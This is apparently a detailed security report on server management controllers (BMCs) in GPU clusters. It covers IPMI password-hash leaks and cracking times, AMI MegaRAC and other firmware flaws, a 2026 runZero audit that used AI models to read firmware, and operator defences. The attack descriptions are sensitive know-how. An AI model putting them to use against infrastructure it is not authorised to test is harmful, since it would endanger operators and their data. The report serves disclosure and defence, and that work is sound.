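In one test, Lava chose two servers from a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and whose published policy allows security testing. The servers had neighbouring addresses and recent Supermicro motherboards. Neither had a shared default password, which Supermicro stopped using years ago to comply with a Californian law. Supermicro now prints a different password on each server's chassis, but the username is still ADMIN and the password is always ten capital letters. Lava recovered both passwords from the hashes and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Lava tested only two servers there, but every Supermicro password in this format is equally easy to guess.

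Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of an HPE iLO 4, a sign that someone had already taken over at least one machine. The note claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed the encryption. Someone had clearly changed the BMC's settings, but they may not have got in by cracking a password hash. The iLO 4 has had other serious flaws, including CVE-2017-12542, which Moore calls the most exploited iLO bug. Lava did not treat the note as proof of widespread attacks through IPMI.

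### How long a password lasts

Ten capital letters give 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible passwords. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour, or about 39 billion guesses a second. The average search would take half that time. In 2013, Farmer was impressed by programs that could try more than 20 million a second. At 20 million, trying every password would have taken 82 days.

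The table applies Lava's estimated rate to random passwords of several kinds.

| Password | Possibilities | Time for eight GPUs to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 capital letters and digits (HPE's factory format) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 72 seconds |
| 10 capital letters (Supermicro's factory format) | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1 hour |
| 12 capital letters | 9.5 × 10^16 | 28 days |
| 10 mixed letters and digits | 8.4 × 10^17 | 8 months |
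| 16 mixed letters and digits | 4.8 × 10^28 | 39 billion years |

Lava's rate may be too low. In a lab test, eight RTX 6000 PRO GPUs tried every password in HPE's format in 32 seconds, more than twice as fast as the table implies. Some HPE passwords are even weaker. Moore found that six of the eleven factory passwords on photographed labels contained only digits.

Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware. Adding two more capital letters would not be enough, because an attacker with 5,400 GPUs could still try every password of 12 capital letters in an hour, and large AI clusters have far more GPUs than that. A random 16-character password would be safe even against a large cluster, because 100,000 GPUs would need about 3 million years to crack it. The password has to be random, since an attacker with a good wordlist might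 quickly guess a 16-character password made from a company's name and the year.

### Why two scans gave different counts

runZero's internet scan found more hosts answering IPMI than Lava's did, but slightly fewer that gave out hashes. Moore's slides also include figures from another pass of the scan and from a sample of devices on private company networks.

| Scan | Hosts answering IPMI | Hosts giving out a hash | Share |
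|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, internet | 36,872 | 24,650 | 66.9% |
| runZero, internet | 40,634 | 24,129 | 59.4% |
| runZero, internet, another pass | 50,945 | 23,288 | 45.7% |
| runZero, private networks | 72,996 | 61,817 | 84.7% |

The three internet scans' counts of hosts that give out hashes are within 6% of each other. Their counts of hosts that answer IPMI differ much more, which is why the percentages look so different.

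The gap may come mainly from what each team counted as an answer. Before login, BMCs can respond to several kinds of IPMI request, but not every BMC responds to all of them. In Moore's data, 37,550 hosts responded to the simplest request and 36,400 to a request for their supported login methods. Both figures are close to Lava's 36,872. If runZero had counted only the 36,400, its share would have been 66.3%, almost the same as Lava's.

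The teams also built their lists of targets differently. Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. runZero combined 79 Shodan searches for particular kinds of device with a search for IPMI across the internet. It classed 22% of the hosts it scanned as decoys, which it left in its totals but did not test further. The usernames each team tried could also have affected the results, because some BMCs send a hash only for an account that exists. Finally, the scans took place at different times, and internet addresses get reassigned.

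About 24,000 BMCs on the internet give out password hashes. Fewer have guessable passwords, and none of these counts measures how many servers attackers could log in to.

### Inside a private management network

In runZero's sample, the flaw is more common on private networks than on the internet, and 85% of the hosts that answered IPMI gave out a hash. Moore thinks the internet figures are skewed by survivor bias, presumably because attackers or owners remove the weakest machines from the internet. Factory passwords also last longer on private networks. Moore found 694 HPE servers in service at 84 organisations with the password from the label, and only six of them were on the public internet.

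A researcher at the firmware security company Eclypsium suggested that attackers did not exploit BMC flaws sooner because they first have to get onto a network with the BMCs. The attacks themselves are easy, but organisations with many BMCs usually keep them off their ordinary networks. This is a good reason to isolate BMCs, but isolation does not stop an intruder who is already inside, for example through a stolen VPN login or a host's link to its own BMC. Such an intruder could request password hashes from the other BMCs unless the network blocks those requests.

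If each BMC has its own Supermicro factory password, an intruder needs about an hour on eight GPUs to crack each one. But if the operator follows NVIDIA's advice and the trays answer IPMI, one shared password could open all 2,304 compute trays in a 128-rack GB200 cluster. It might also open their Redfish and web pages, which often share credentials with IPMI, according to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026). An air gap would not stop the guessing, because an intruder who can run jobs on the cluster could use the cluster's GPUs.

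Moore recommends that operators turn off IPMI and use only Redfish where they can, which would stop BMCs from giving out password hashes. Sites with older tools that need IPMI could block port 623 for everything except the control servers, and give each BMC its own random username and password. An intruder would then get no hash from BMCs that refuse unknown usernames, and couldn't crack the hashes from the others.

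BTW Media treats strong passwords as only a second layer of protection, because they do not stop strangers from reaching the login exchange. Judging by the arithmetic, a random 16-character password should defeat guessing. But it does not protect against cipher suite zero or a bug that skips the password check, so operators still need to restrict who can reach port 623.

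## AMI MegaRAC: one firmware flaw shared by many server brands

Servers from many brands leak IPMI password hashes because they follow the same standard. Brands can also share a programming mistake if they buy their BMC firmware from the same company. AMI, which makes MegaRAC, is the leading supplier of BMC firmware, according to Eclypsium's 2023 blog post *BMC&C*. AMI's customers include Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*.

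### How a fix gets from AMI to an operator

AMI writes a base version of MegaRAC and licenses it to server makers. Each maker adapts the code to its own boards and gives the result its own version number, as Paul Asadoorian explained in Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54* (2025). When AMI fixes a flaw in the base version, each maker has to build the fix into its own firmware and publish an update before operators can install it.

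According to Fischer's *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, Thomas-Krenn, which sells servers based on Asus and Supermicro hardware, tests updates itself before offering them. Customers who can't wait can download the newest version from Asus or Supermicro.

The delays are best documented for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets anyone who can reach a BMC's Redfish service take control without a password. AMI published the flaw and its fix on 11 March 2025. The table shows when some server makers followed. It draws on a notice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025), Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) and Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025).

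| Maker | Product | What happened | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | Cray XD670 GPU server | Advisory, with a fix in version 1.19 | 0 |
| Asus | Four motherboards | Updates with dates from 12 to 28 March, which appeared online in late April | 1 to 17 by the dates on the files, about 44 by when they appeared |
| Lenovo | Servers | Update | 37 |
| Gigabyte | Servers and motherboards with two ASPEED chips | Advisory listing the fixed versions | 45 |

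Network World dates HPE's update to 20 March, nine days after AMI's, but HPE was among the fastest either way. HPE probably had advance notice. GCVE's public vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), lists 28 November 2024 as the date AMI reserved the CVE number, so AMI had more than three months to warn its customers.

Some older MegaRAC flaws took far longer to pass through the supply chain. Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2022-40259 in December 2022, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in HPE Cloudline CL4150 Gen10 Server* (2025) still listed it 25 months later, though HPE may have had a fix before then. CERT/CC, a centre that passes vulnerability reports to vendors, notified AMI of another flaw, CVE-2023-28863, in January 2023, but notified Fujitsu, whose servers had the same flaw, almost 11 months later. Fujitsu issued its statement in August 2024, 19 months after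 AMI was notified.

Operators then add their own delay, because updating a BMC takes the server out of service. Vlad Babkin, the Eclypsium researcher who found CVE-2024-54085, said many operators are afraid to update BMCs at all, and that he had not seen a BMC that updates itself. New servers can also arrive with the flaw if they left the factory before the patch. Some old servers will never get a patch because the maker has stopped supporting them.

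Operators may also have trouble finding out which servers need the patch. One brand may use several kinds of BMC firmware. HPE, for example, uses its own iLO firmware in its ProLiant servers but MegaRAC in its Cray and Apollo lines. A scanner that compared vendors' version numbers with AMI's could easily get the answer wrong, because AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5, while Gigabyte's fixed versions include 12.61.35 and HPE's is 1.19. Babkin thought the only precise test was to try the attack, and Eclypsium released a tool for this on 2 July 2025. An operator without such a test would have to look up each model's advisory.

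### What NVIDIA's audit found

NVIDIA's offensive security team found several MegaRAC flaws while examining NVIDIA's own hardware, according to the listing for its talk *Breaking BMC*, given at the DEF CON hacker conference on 12 August 2023. In a summary published in 2025, NVIDIA said the team had no source code, so it extracted the firmware from a device image and reverse-engineered the compiled programs. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

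One of these flaws weakens the use of random BMC usernames as a defence against the IPMI password leak. MegaRAC's login code compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so it took slightly longer to reject a name when more of its first characters were correct. The team worked out a valid username from the response times, used it to get the password hash, and guessed the password from word lists. On an unpatched MegaRAC BMC, a random username therefore gives little protection, though a long random password would still resist guessing.

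A more serious flaw was in the code that logs login attempts. It copied the caller's input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fit. Input that was too long overwrote adjacent memory, and the team used this to run its own code on the BMC without logging in.

Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and modern operating systems have several protections that make it harder to use. The team found that the BMC firmware lacked all of these:

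| Protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | Stops the processor from running code that an attacker has placed in a program's working memory |
| Stack cookies | Put a check value in memory, so that a program can detect an overflow and stop |
| Address space layout randomisation | Loads programs at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim |
| Control-flow integrity | Stops a program from jumping to places that its programmers didn't intend |
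| Sandboxing | Limits what an attacker can do after taking over one program |

These protections leave the mistake in place, but an attacker would usually need to find more flaws to get around them. Without the protections, NVIDIA's team did not find the exploit difficult to write. Adding them would also help against undiscovered flaws, so it would be more useful than fixing only the 18 known flaws.

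Several of the other flaws required a BMC login. One let the team query the BMC's user database. The passwords in it were encrypted, but the keys were stored with them, so the team recovered the password for every account. Another let a logged-in user read and change the memory of the program that handles IPMI. The team used it to turn on a hidden file download feature, then combined that with another flaw to copy the BMC's protected password file.

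The team then went from the BMC to the host through the remote console. Secure Boot was off on that host, but if it had been on, the team could have turned it off in the host's setup menu unless the menu was password-protected. A password would probably not stop the team's other method, writing directly to the chip that holds the host's firmware settings, because that bypasses the menu.

NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them and coordinated fixes with its customers. NVIDIA issued CVE numbers itself so that its own customers could act before AMI's formal notices were ready. Babkin suspects that some server makers never applied all the fixes because some of the flaws looked minor. He says one flaw that NVIDIA described as a way to read a password can also let an attacker run commands.

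### Eclypsium's findings of 2022 and 2023

Eclypsium did its own search for flaws in MegaRAC using stolen source code, in case criminals were doing the same. Criminals had attacked Gigabyte with ransomware and posted some of its files online, including code that belonged to AMI. Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022, when the files had been online for more than a year. The download was unreliable, and the criminals had forgotten to link the last part of the archive, so Eclypsium guessed that part's address. It then rebuilt the archive and confirmed that the code was real.

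The security firm Eclypsium disclosed five vulnerabilities in AMI's MegaRAC firmware between December 2022 and January 2023. One let attackers run code through Redfish, and another was a default password that gave full control of the BMC. Lenovo's advisory on three of the five, *AMI MegaRAC SP-X BMC Vulnerabilities*, lists their scope as "Industry-wide".

In July 2023, Eclypsium disclosed two more flaws:

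- CVE-2023-34329 let an outsider log in by pretending to be the server's own host.
- CVE-2023-34330 was a development feature, on by default, that ran any code the host sent to the BMC.

Together, these flaws let an attacker without a password run code on a BMC from anywhere on its network. Eclypsium rated the combination 10, the maximum severity, and knew of no attacks that used these flaws. runZero found more flaws in MegaRAC in its 2026 audit.

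### CVE-2024-54085: posing as the host

MegaRAC offers Redfish on the management network and on an internal link to the host, called the host interface. Some servers require no password on the internal link, on the assumption that only the host can use it. The firmware therefore has to identify which requests come from the host. The vulnerable versions relied on address information that the sender could alter, so anyone who could reach Redfish could pose as the host and create an administrator account.

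The 2023 login flaw, CVE-2023-34329, worked in almost the same way. AMI had fixed it, and Eclypsium found the new flaw while examining the fix. Eclypsium could not tell whether the fix was incomplete or a later change elsewhere in the firmware had reintroduced the problem. Either way, an operator who installed the 2023 update could still be vulnerable.

The flaw affects MegaRAC SPx from version 12.0 up to 12.7, and from 13.0 up to 13.5, not counting the fixed versions themselves. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, published a week after AMI's fix, confirmed it in three makers' products, with varying strength of evidence:

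- On the HPE Cray XD670, Eclypsium tested older firmware on a real machine and version 1.17, then the latest, on an emulated one. HPE sells this server, which has eight NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs, for training large AI models.
- On an Asus server, it tested an emulated copy of the firmware.
- For an ASRock Rack device, it only read the code.

Lenovo and Gigabyte later published fixes. GCVE's entry lists nine NetApp products, and The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* adds Siemens and Blackcore. Thomas-Krenn's Supermicro-based servers do not have the flaw. Neither do Dell's servers, which use Dell's own BMC firmware, but Eclypsium found Dell switches that run MegaRAC.

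Eclypsium found about 1,000 MegaRAC devices on the public internet with a Shodan search in March 2025, while Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110. Censys identified them by security certificates that it believes AMI issued, and could not see their firmware versions, so its count probably includes some that had already been patched. It may also include decoys, since Asadoorian noticed that Shodan had labelled some of its own results as decoys.

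These counts exclude vulnerable BMCs on private networks. Babkin pointed out that a data centre with 50,000 servers has at least 50,000 BMCs, and that none of them would normally have a public address. All or none of them could run MegaRAC, depending on what the operator bought.

On the older version of the CVSS scale, Eclypsium scored the flaw 10 for a BMC on the internet and 9.6 for one that attackers can reach only from a neighbouring network. In practice, isolation matters much more than you would expect from that small difference, because an attacker first has to get onto the neighbouring network. The scores are a better guide to the danger once the attacker is there.

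### What is known about the attacks

On 25 June 2025, 106 days after AMI published its fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA (2025) cited "evidence of active exploitation" but did not publish it.

It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, but attackers may have exploited others before it. Moore's slides describe a 2017 HPE iLO flaw as heavily exploited, and Babkin acknowledged that earlier attacks could have gone unnoticed. Few organisations run security software on their BMCs, so such attacks would be easy to miss.

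CISA's listing required US federal civilian agencies to apply a fix or other protection within three weeks, by 16 July, or to stop using the product, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*. Chase Snyder of Eclypsium doubted that all the agencies would patch in time and expected some to rely on other protections.

Very little is public about the attacks. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* said there appeared to be no public reports describing them when CISA listed the flaw. A week later, Eclypsium had no evidence of who was responsible. Asadoorian had asked a language model, which suggested several hacking groups, most of them Chinese, but this was only a guess based on the type of target. CISA's entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown". It is also unclear how the attackers reached the BMCs, what they did next, or whether they targeted any GPU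 servers.

It is also unclear when the attacks began. Eclypsium knew of none in March 2025, when it published an article that included a working demonstration of the flaw. Attackers may have copied that demonstration, which appeared weeks before Lenovo and Gigabyte published their fixes. They could also have found the flaw on their own, because the firmware is not encrypted and Eclypsium considered an exploit easy to write.

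The flaw remains a likely target. In October 2026, the statistical model EPSS estimated a 61% chance that attackers would use it in the next 30 days, higher than for 99% of other flaws.

### Can one BMC endanger a whole management network?

Eclypsium warns that an attacker who takes over one BMC could spread across a management network and force thousands of servers to restart over and over. It has demonstrated the restarts on only one server. Using the 2023 flaws, Babkin wrote a script of about three lines that shut the server down every ten seconds, before it could finish starting. Babkin believes it would also be easy to block the operator's access to the BMC, but the demonstration did not include this. Several conditions would have to hold for an attacker to do the same to a whole cluster from one BMC.

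The attacker first has to get into a BMC, and one way is through the host. According to *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a paper from the Black Hat security conference, an attacker with administrator rights on a host could take over its BMC in most deployments, even if the BMC was fully patched. Some newer BMCs let operators turn off access from the host, but Wes Dobry of Eclypsium warned that this also disables some useful functions.

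To attack neighboring BMCs, the attacker then has to run programs on the first one, which CVE-2024-54085 does not allow by itself. The flaw gives the attacker an administrator's access to the web pages and Redfish functions, which is enough to turn off that server or change its settings. To run programs, the attacker needs another flaw, such as one of those NVIDIA found, or a BMC on which an administrator can turn on a command line. The BMC's Linux system and built-in scripting language then make it a good base for attacking others.

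An attack can also spread directly from one BMC to another only if the network lets them connect. BMCs don't need to connect to each other, since only the control servers should give them orders. Babkin recommends blocking all traffic between BMCs and treating any attempt by one to contact another as a sign that someone has broken into its server. This is probably the cheapest way to stop direct spread between BMCs. It would not protect the control servers, which a compromised BMC may still be able to reach. If the BMCs use the company's central account system for logins, an attacker might also steal a company password from one and use it elsewhere.

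Finally, the other BMCs must have a weakness the attacker can use, such as the same unpatched flaw or a shared password. Large operators tend to buy thousands of identical servers, so this condition is often easy to meet. Eclypsium's 2023 article makes this point about "homogeneous" data centres. Its 2025 article uses "heterogeneous" in an almost identical sentence, probably by mistake, because a mixture of firmware would slow the attack down. In a GB200 cluster, all the compute trays could have the same BMC firmware and password.

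An attacker on an administrator's computer or a head node could attack every BMC directly, and Dobry noted that attacking a thousand would take no more effort than attacking one. Blocking traffic between BMCs would not help, because the attack would come from a machine that is allowed to connect to them. Dobry would therefore let only the provisioning systems connect to BMCs, with no direct access for people. This removes administrators' computers as a route but makes the provisioning systems even more important to protect.

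Recovery could take days. An attacker can change a BMC's firmware so that it reports a successful update without installing one, so technicians might have to rewrite the memory chips by hand. If this took 30 minutes per tray, the 2,304 trays of a 128-rack GB200 cluster would need 1,152 hours of work, or six days with eight technicians working at all times. Replaceable BMC cards would make this faster, but few sites are likely to keep thousands of spares. Babkin pointed out that the operator would have to shut down all the infected machines first, since any still running could reinfect the repaired ones.

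Repairing some damage would require new parts. Eclypsium cites an experiment in which researchers used malicious BMC firmware to send 2.84 volts to processors rated for 1.52, destroying two of them.

The attack does not require an internet connection. The attacker needs only one machine inside the cluster that can reach a BMC, and could schedule the shutdowns for a date long after losing access. An air gap would make it harder to get in, but would not stop an attack already in place.

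## The 2026 runZero audit of server management controllers

Most of the flaws that NVIDIA's team and Eclypsium found came from studying one family of BMC firmware, MegaRAC. In the summer of 2026, HD Moore's company, runZero, examined firmware from 40 vendors, using AI models to help read it. Moore presented the results in August at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences.

The team paid particular attention to the code that handles IPMI, which runZero says researchers had rarely re-examined since Farmer's work in 2013. Moore counts only one flaw published in that code between 2013 and the audit. Google's researchers found that flaw, CVE-2021-39296, in OpenBMC, and it let an outsider become an administrator. The count seems too low, because CERT/CC had also warned that attackers could hijack IPMI sessions on several makers' BMCs, but the list is still short for code that runs in so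 many servers.

### How the team searched

The team collected 282 firmware versions. Ordinary tools could extract a complete file system for 33 of the 40 vendors. HPE's iLO firmware is a single large program with no file system, so the team had to rebuild its layout before reading it. The team could not read Huawei's older firmware because Huawei encrypts it with a key that stays inside a chip on the board.

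A decompiler then turned the compiled programs back into approximate source code, and AI models searched it for mistakes. To test the models' reliability, Moore gave eight of them, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, the same piece of iLO 4's IPMI code. The team had a list of 12 weaknesses in that code, each of which it had rechecked line by line. All eight models found six of the weaknesses, while two others were each found by only one model. Moore also marked models down for describing security checks that the code did not have.

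Moore advises running several models on each file, counting how many agree, and rating the severity by hand. Agreement helps filter out invented flaws, but it can also discard real ones. One of the two weaknesses that a single model found, and that a majority vote would have discarded, was that iLO 4 does not check which address a session's messages come from. This makes a session easier to hijack.

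In about a month, the models processed 38 billion tokens (the pieces of text that they read and write). They wrote 161 million, and most of the rest came from rereading the same material. Half of the tokens were used to measure how common the flaws were in real devices, 6% to develop exploits, and 5% to unpack and analyse the firmware. Most of this firmware is public, so attackers could probably run a similar search, and they could skip measuring how common the flaws are.

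The team then tried running the firmware in an emulator, software that imitates a BMC chip. Six images from four vendors started up fully on an emulated ASPEED AST2600, where the team found two ways around the login. For 69 other sets of unpacked files, the team could run individual programs, such as the one behind the login page. HPE's firmware did not start in the emulator, so the team could study iLO only by reading its code and testing real machines.

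Finally, the team tested nine physical servers of five models from two makers, probably HPE and Supermicro, judging by the results that Moore marks as tested on hardware.

### From 620 leads to 123 findings

Most of what the models and the team suspected turned out to be wrong, already public or impossible to settle. Moore gives five counts.

| Stage | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Leads from reading the firmware | 620 | Everything that seemed worth following up |
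| Leads set aside early | 210 | 64 default passwords, 48 shared keys, 45 known flaws, 53 that were already findings |
| Leads tracked with evidence | 313 | 273 that the team still could not settle |
| Confirmed findings | 123 | 9 critical, 14 high, 100 medium or lower |
| Draft advisories | 35 | Eight vendors, with a reserved CVE number for each advisory |

The rows do not subtract exactly because the team made the counts on different dates. Some of the 273 unresolved leads may be real flaws.

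The 123 findings cover 31 vendors, and some of the findings are in products other than server BMCs. Dell and H3C have 12 each, but Lantronix, which makes devices for remote access to serial consoles, has 11, and Eaton, which makes power equipment, has 9.

The team wrote up 396 experiments that did not work. In one, it suspected that a BMC's web session numbers were predictable, then found that they came from the chip's hardware random number generator. Moore lists five such false leads. Three had reached a draft advisory before the team caught the mistake, and two had gone to a vendor, with caveats. A few of the 123 findings may also be false, particularly those the team could not test on a real device.

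The AI models that read the vendors' code found no known flaws in the third-party components bundled into the firmware, while an outside toolkit found seven candidates. Reading code with AI models therefore did not replace checking which old components a BMC contains.

### What the team proved on real servers

The team aimed to start with no password and end up running code on the host. This meant opening a session, becoming an administrator, running programs on the BMC, installing modified firmware, and then getting into the host. Moore describes the goals as mostly complete but "spotty".

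The early steps have the best evidence. On an HPE iLO 4, the team used a memory error in the SSH service, which administrators use for command-line access, to read the server's factory password without logging in. The password worked, and the team read it again after a restart. It is unclear whether version 2.82, HPE's last release for iLO 4, has the same error, because the code Moore shows is from version 2.30. In all, the team has 15 demonstrations of running its own code.

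The later steps are harder. On iLO 4, an attacker can get into the host through the BMC's access to host memory, but in August Moore had not finished working on that step for boards with ASPEED chips. The newer AST2600 lets the BMC write to the host's memory but not read it.

An administrator on the BMC can already control the host through the remote console, so an attacker could control or wreck the server without the missing last step. An attacker who wants to read the host's memory unnoticed would need that step, which is harder.

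The seven products Moore highlights include Dell's iDRAC 10, Supermicro's X14 generation and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card. The physical tests covered only two makers, so the evidence for the others comes mainly from emulation and reading code.

### Four common mistakes

Many of the flaws are versions of four mistakes, which appear in firmware from companies that wrote their code separately.

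Some BMCs accepted IPMI login steps out of order. A caller should name an account before proving that it knows the password. Some BMCs accepted the proof from a caller that had never named an account, so they checked it against whatever values were in memory when the BMC started. Others let a caller name a different account after the session was open, which moved the session to that account. Moore lists CVE-2026-65219 for the first mistake, and CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 for the second.

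During login, the two sides agree on how to encrypt and authenticate later messages. Each message also has a label, set by the sender, that marks it as protected or unprotected. In firmware from three vendors, the BMC followed the label instead of the agreement, so it carried out unprotected commands that it should have rejected. CVE-2026-65205 and CVE-2026-65216 cover this mistake, which is similar to the one in CERT/CC's earlier warning.

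To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs the number of someone else's open session. These numbers cross the network unencrypted, and on one vendor's BMCs they are also predictable, so the attacker can guess them without seeing the traffic. About 22% of the devices in runZero's internal sample had predictable or fixed session numbers. In a GPU cluster, monitoring software that uses IPMI may hold sessions open all day, which would give an attacker many to target.

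Some vendors put the same secret key into every copy of their firmware, so anyone who downloads the firmware can extract it. Supermicro's own version of the IPMI login checked the caller's proof against a constant in the firmware, and OpenBMC could be made to check it against a default value. Huawei's openUBMC has a default key for SNMP, an older monitoring protocol. This key gives full administrator rights, and changing the administrator's password does not remove it.

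**Memory errors reachable before login.** Moore found that SSH, web and IPMI services on some BMCs copy a caller's input without properly checking its length, as in the MegaRAC flaw that NVIDIA's team found in 2023. iLO 4 also lacks stack cookies, address randomisation and a non-executable stack, three of the protections that NVIDIA's team found missing from MegaRAC. Another such error is in the code that handles firmware updates for components, which relies on the lengths it receives before the BMC checks the update's signature. This supports Moore's concern about counterfeit network cards.

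### Advisories and patches

*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) described the flaws as "largely unpatched" at the time of DEF CON in August. Moore left the slides' section on the details blank while the vendors worked on disclosure. runZero named eight affected products or makers: OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. It promised to publish details as the deadlines agreed with vendors expired.

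OpenBMC was the first large firmware project in runZero's disclosures. On 15 September 2026, the company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let attackers bypass the login and raise their privileges. The flaws match two checks in Moore's scanner, one for the default key and one for sessions that change accounts. CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 are probably among them, because their descriptions match the fault that the session check looks for.

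OpenBMC is open source, so a fix has to pass from the project to each company that builds on it, much as AMI's fixes pass through server makers. In early December, runZero still listed no fixed versions for any of the eight in its general notice, and told operators to watch each vendor's advisories. It is unclear how many OpenBMC-based servers had a fix by then. Moore's scanner can test whether a BMC still has the default-key flaw.

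IBM's Power servers are a downstream example, although neither flaw described here has a stated link to runZero. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* covers an OpenBMC flaw that let read-only users make themselves administrators. It affected IBM's firmware up to FW1060.71 in one release line and up to FW1110.20 in another. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists a different flaw, CVE-2026-18849, in the update process, which affects the older line up to FW1060.80. An operator who updated to FW1060.80 to fix the first flaw would apparently still have the second.

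Other serious flaws were reported outside the audit. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) describes one in Cisco's management controller that let attackers change user passwords without logging in. The flaw had a patch but no workaround.

Some of the team's leads were flaws that vendors had already fixed. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analyses one of these, a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that gives a logged-in attacker full control of the BMC's operating system. Moore's team could also force some BMCs back to older firmware, so patches help less against an attacker who already has an administrator's login.

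### The share of devices open to takeover

runZero scanned the internet and also used a sample of devices from its customers' private networks. Moore then counted how many devices an attacker could take over without a password, first using only the flaws that were public before the audit, then adding the new ones.

| | Internet sample | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
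| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to takeover, known flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open to takeover, with the new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

These figures come from the summary tables in Moore's Black Hat slides. Other slides in that talk use a total of 126,151 internet devices. The DEF CON slides give different rates, rising from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% internally. The DEF CON rates also count default and weak passwords, which explains the higher starting rates but not the lower final internet rate.

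The rates leave out devices whose only weakness is that they send out a password hash, so an attacker who could crack those hashes would get into more devices.

The scanner looked for signs of each flaw without changing the device, so the table counts devices that appear vulnerable, whether or not anyone has broken into them. The rates also describe a mix of brands and ages, whereas in a GPU cluster with thousands of identical trays, a given flaw would probably affect either almost all of the trays or none.

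### Why internal networks look worse

For flaws known before the audit, the internal rate was 8.3%, four times the internet rate. Part of the gap comes from decoys that Moore left in the internet total, since the internal sample had none. Without them, the internet rate would be about 2.5%, still far below the internal rate.

With the new findings included, removing the decoys raises the internet rate from 22.9% to about 29%, almost exactly the internal rate. The two samples therefore differ mostly in how common the old flaws are. This fits Moore's survivor bias explanation, because owners could not have taken machines off the internet over flaws that nobody knew about.

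Internal devices also get less attention. Kerner reports that some of the BMCs Moore found were on machines with a million dollars of GPU hardware and had a web login with no password. Administrators may not know that a BMC is on the wrong network. On a server with a shared port, a settings reset can make the BMC automatically take an address on whatever network the cable connects to. Moore blames this kind of accident for many of the BMCs exposed to the internet, and it could also put one on an office network.

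The samples differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. The internal devices belong to companies that chose to buy a security scanner, so they may be better or worse secured than average. The mix of brands also seems to differ, since 99.5% of the password hashes in the internal sample used SHA-1, while two-thirds of those on the internet used MD5. The internal figures are still probably more relevant to the operator of a private GPU cluster, whose management network is more like the networks in that sample.

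### Most findings need a login

Most of the 123 findings are useless to someone without a password, and 100 of them rate as medium or lower. This has little effect on the rates in the table, which count only takeovers that need no password. Moore attributes the password-free attacks to four chains of flaws in very common firmware from three vendors. The names of the scanner's checks suggest that these are HPE, Supermicro and OpenBMC.

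A login is also often easy to get. IPMI gives out password hashes, and Moore found 1,442 Dell devices and 1,138 devices with AMI or ASRock firmware that still used the default password printed in the manual.

Accounts with few rights may be more powerful than administrators expect. On 19 of 22 product lines, the firmware requires only the lowest account level for access to the host's text console. On six vendors' servers, it requires only an ordinary user account for a command that can change the power and temperature settings of AMD processors. Moore cautions that a BMC may enforce stricter levels than those written in its firmware. An operator who gives a monitoring tool a "read-only" account should test what that account can do.

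Some of the flaws that need a login would also help an attacker spread. One vendor's BMCs accept a configuration backup without checking who made it, so an attacker with an administrator's login can restore an altered backup and run programs on the BMC (CVE-2026-65221, medium severity). The team got this to work on about four generations of hardware, and a reset does not remove the change. A flaw of this kind would give an attacker using CVE-2024-54085 a way to run programs on the BMC, which CVE-2024-54085 does not provide on its own.

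### The firm sells scanning tools

Moore, runZero, NetRise and Dragos all gain if operators worry about their BMCs. Moore co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding vulnerable devices, and its notice about the flaws ends with instructions for finding affected devices with that software. Dragos, an industrial security company, has since bought both runZero and NetRise, which analysed firmware for the audit.

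runZero's commercial interest is a reason to check the numbers, but not to dismiss them. Moore released the scanner, OOBscan, as free software, so others can repeat the internet scan. Leaving the decoys in the total also made the internet rates look lower, while higher rates would have been better for sales. The internal sample is harder to check because it comes from customers' private data.

The findings are also difficult for outsiders to judge. A reserved CVE number does not mean that a vendor has agreed that the flaw exists, and until the vendors publish their advisories, runZero's own account is the only evidence for most of the 35 findings. The OpenBMC disclosure is better evidence because anyone can check it against OpenBMC's public code.

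### What Moore tells operators to do

Moore lists six controls in order of priority. The table combines two of them, turning off IPMI and using only Redfish, because they amount to the same thing.

| Control | What it prevents | Difficulty in a large GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off IPMI, use only Redfish, and limit which addresses can connect | Hash disclosure and the flaws in IPMI logins and sessions | Older tools may need IPMI |
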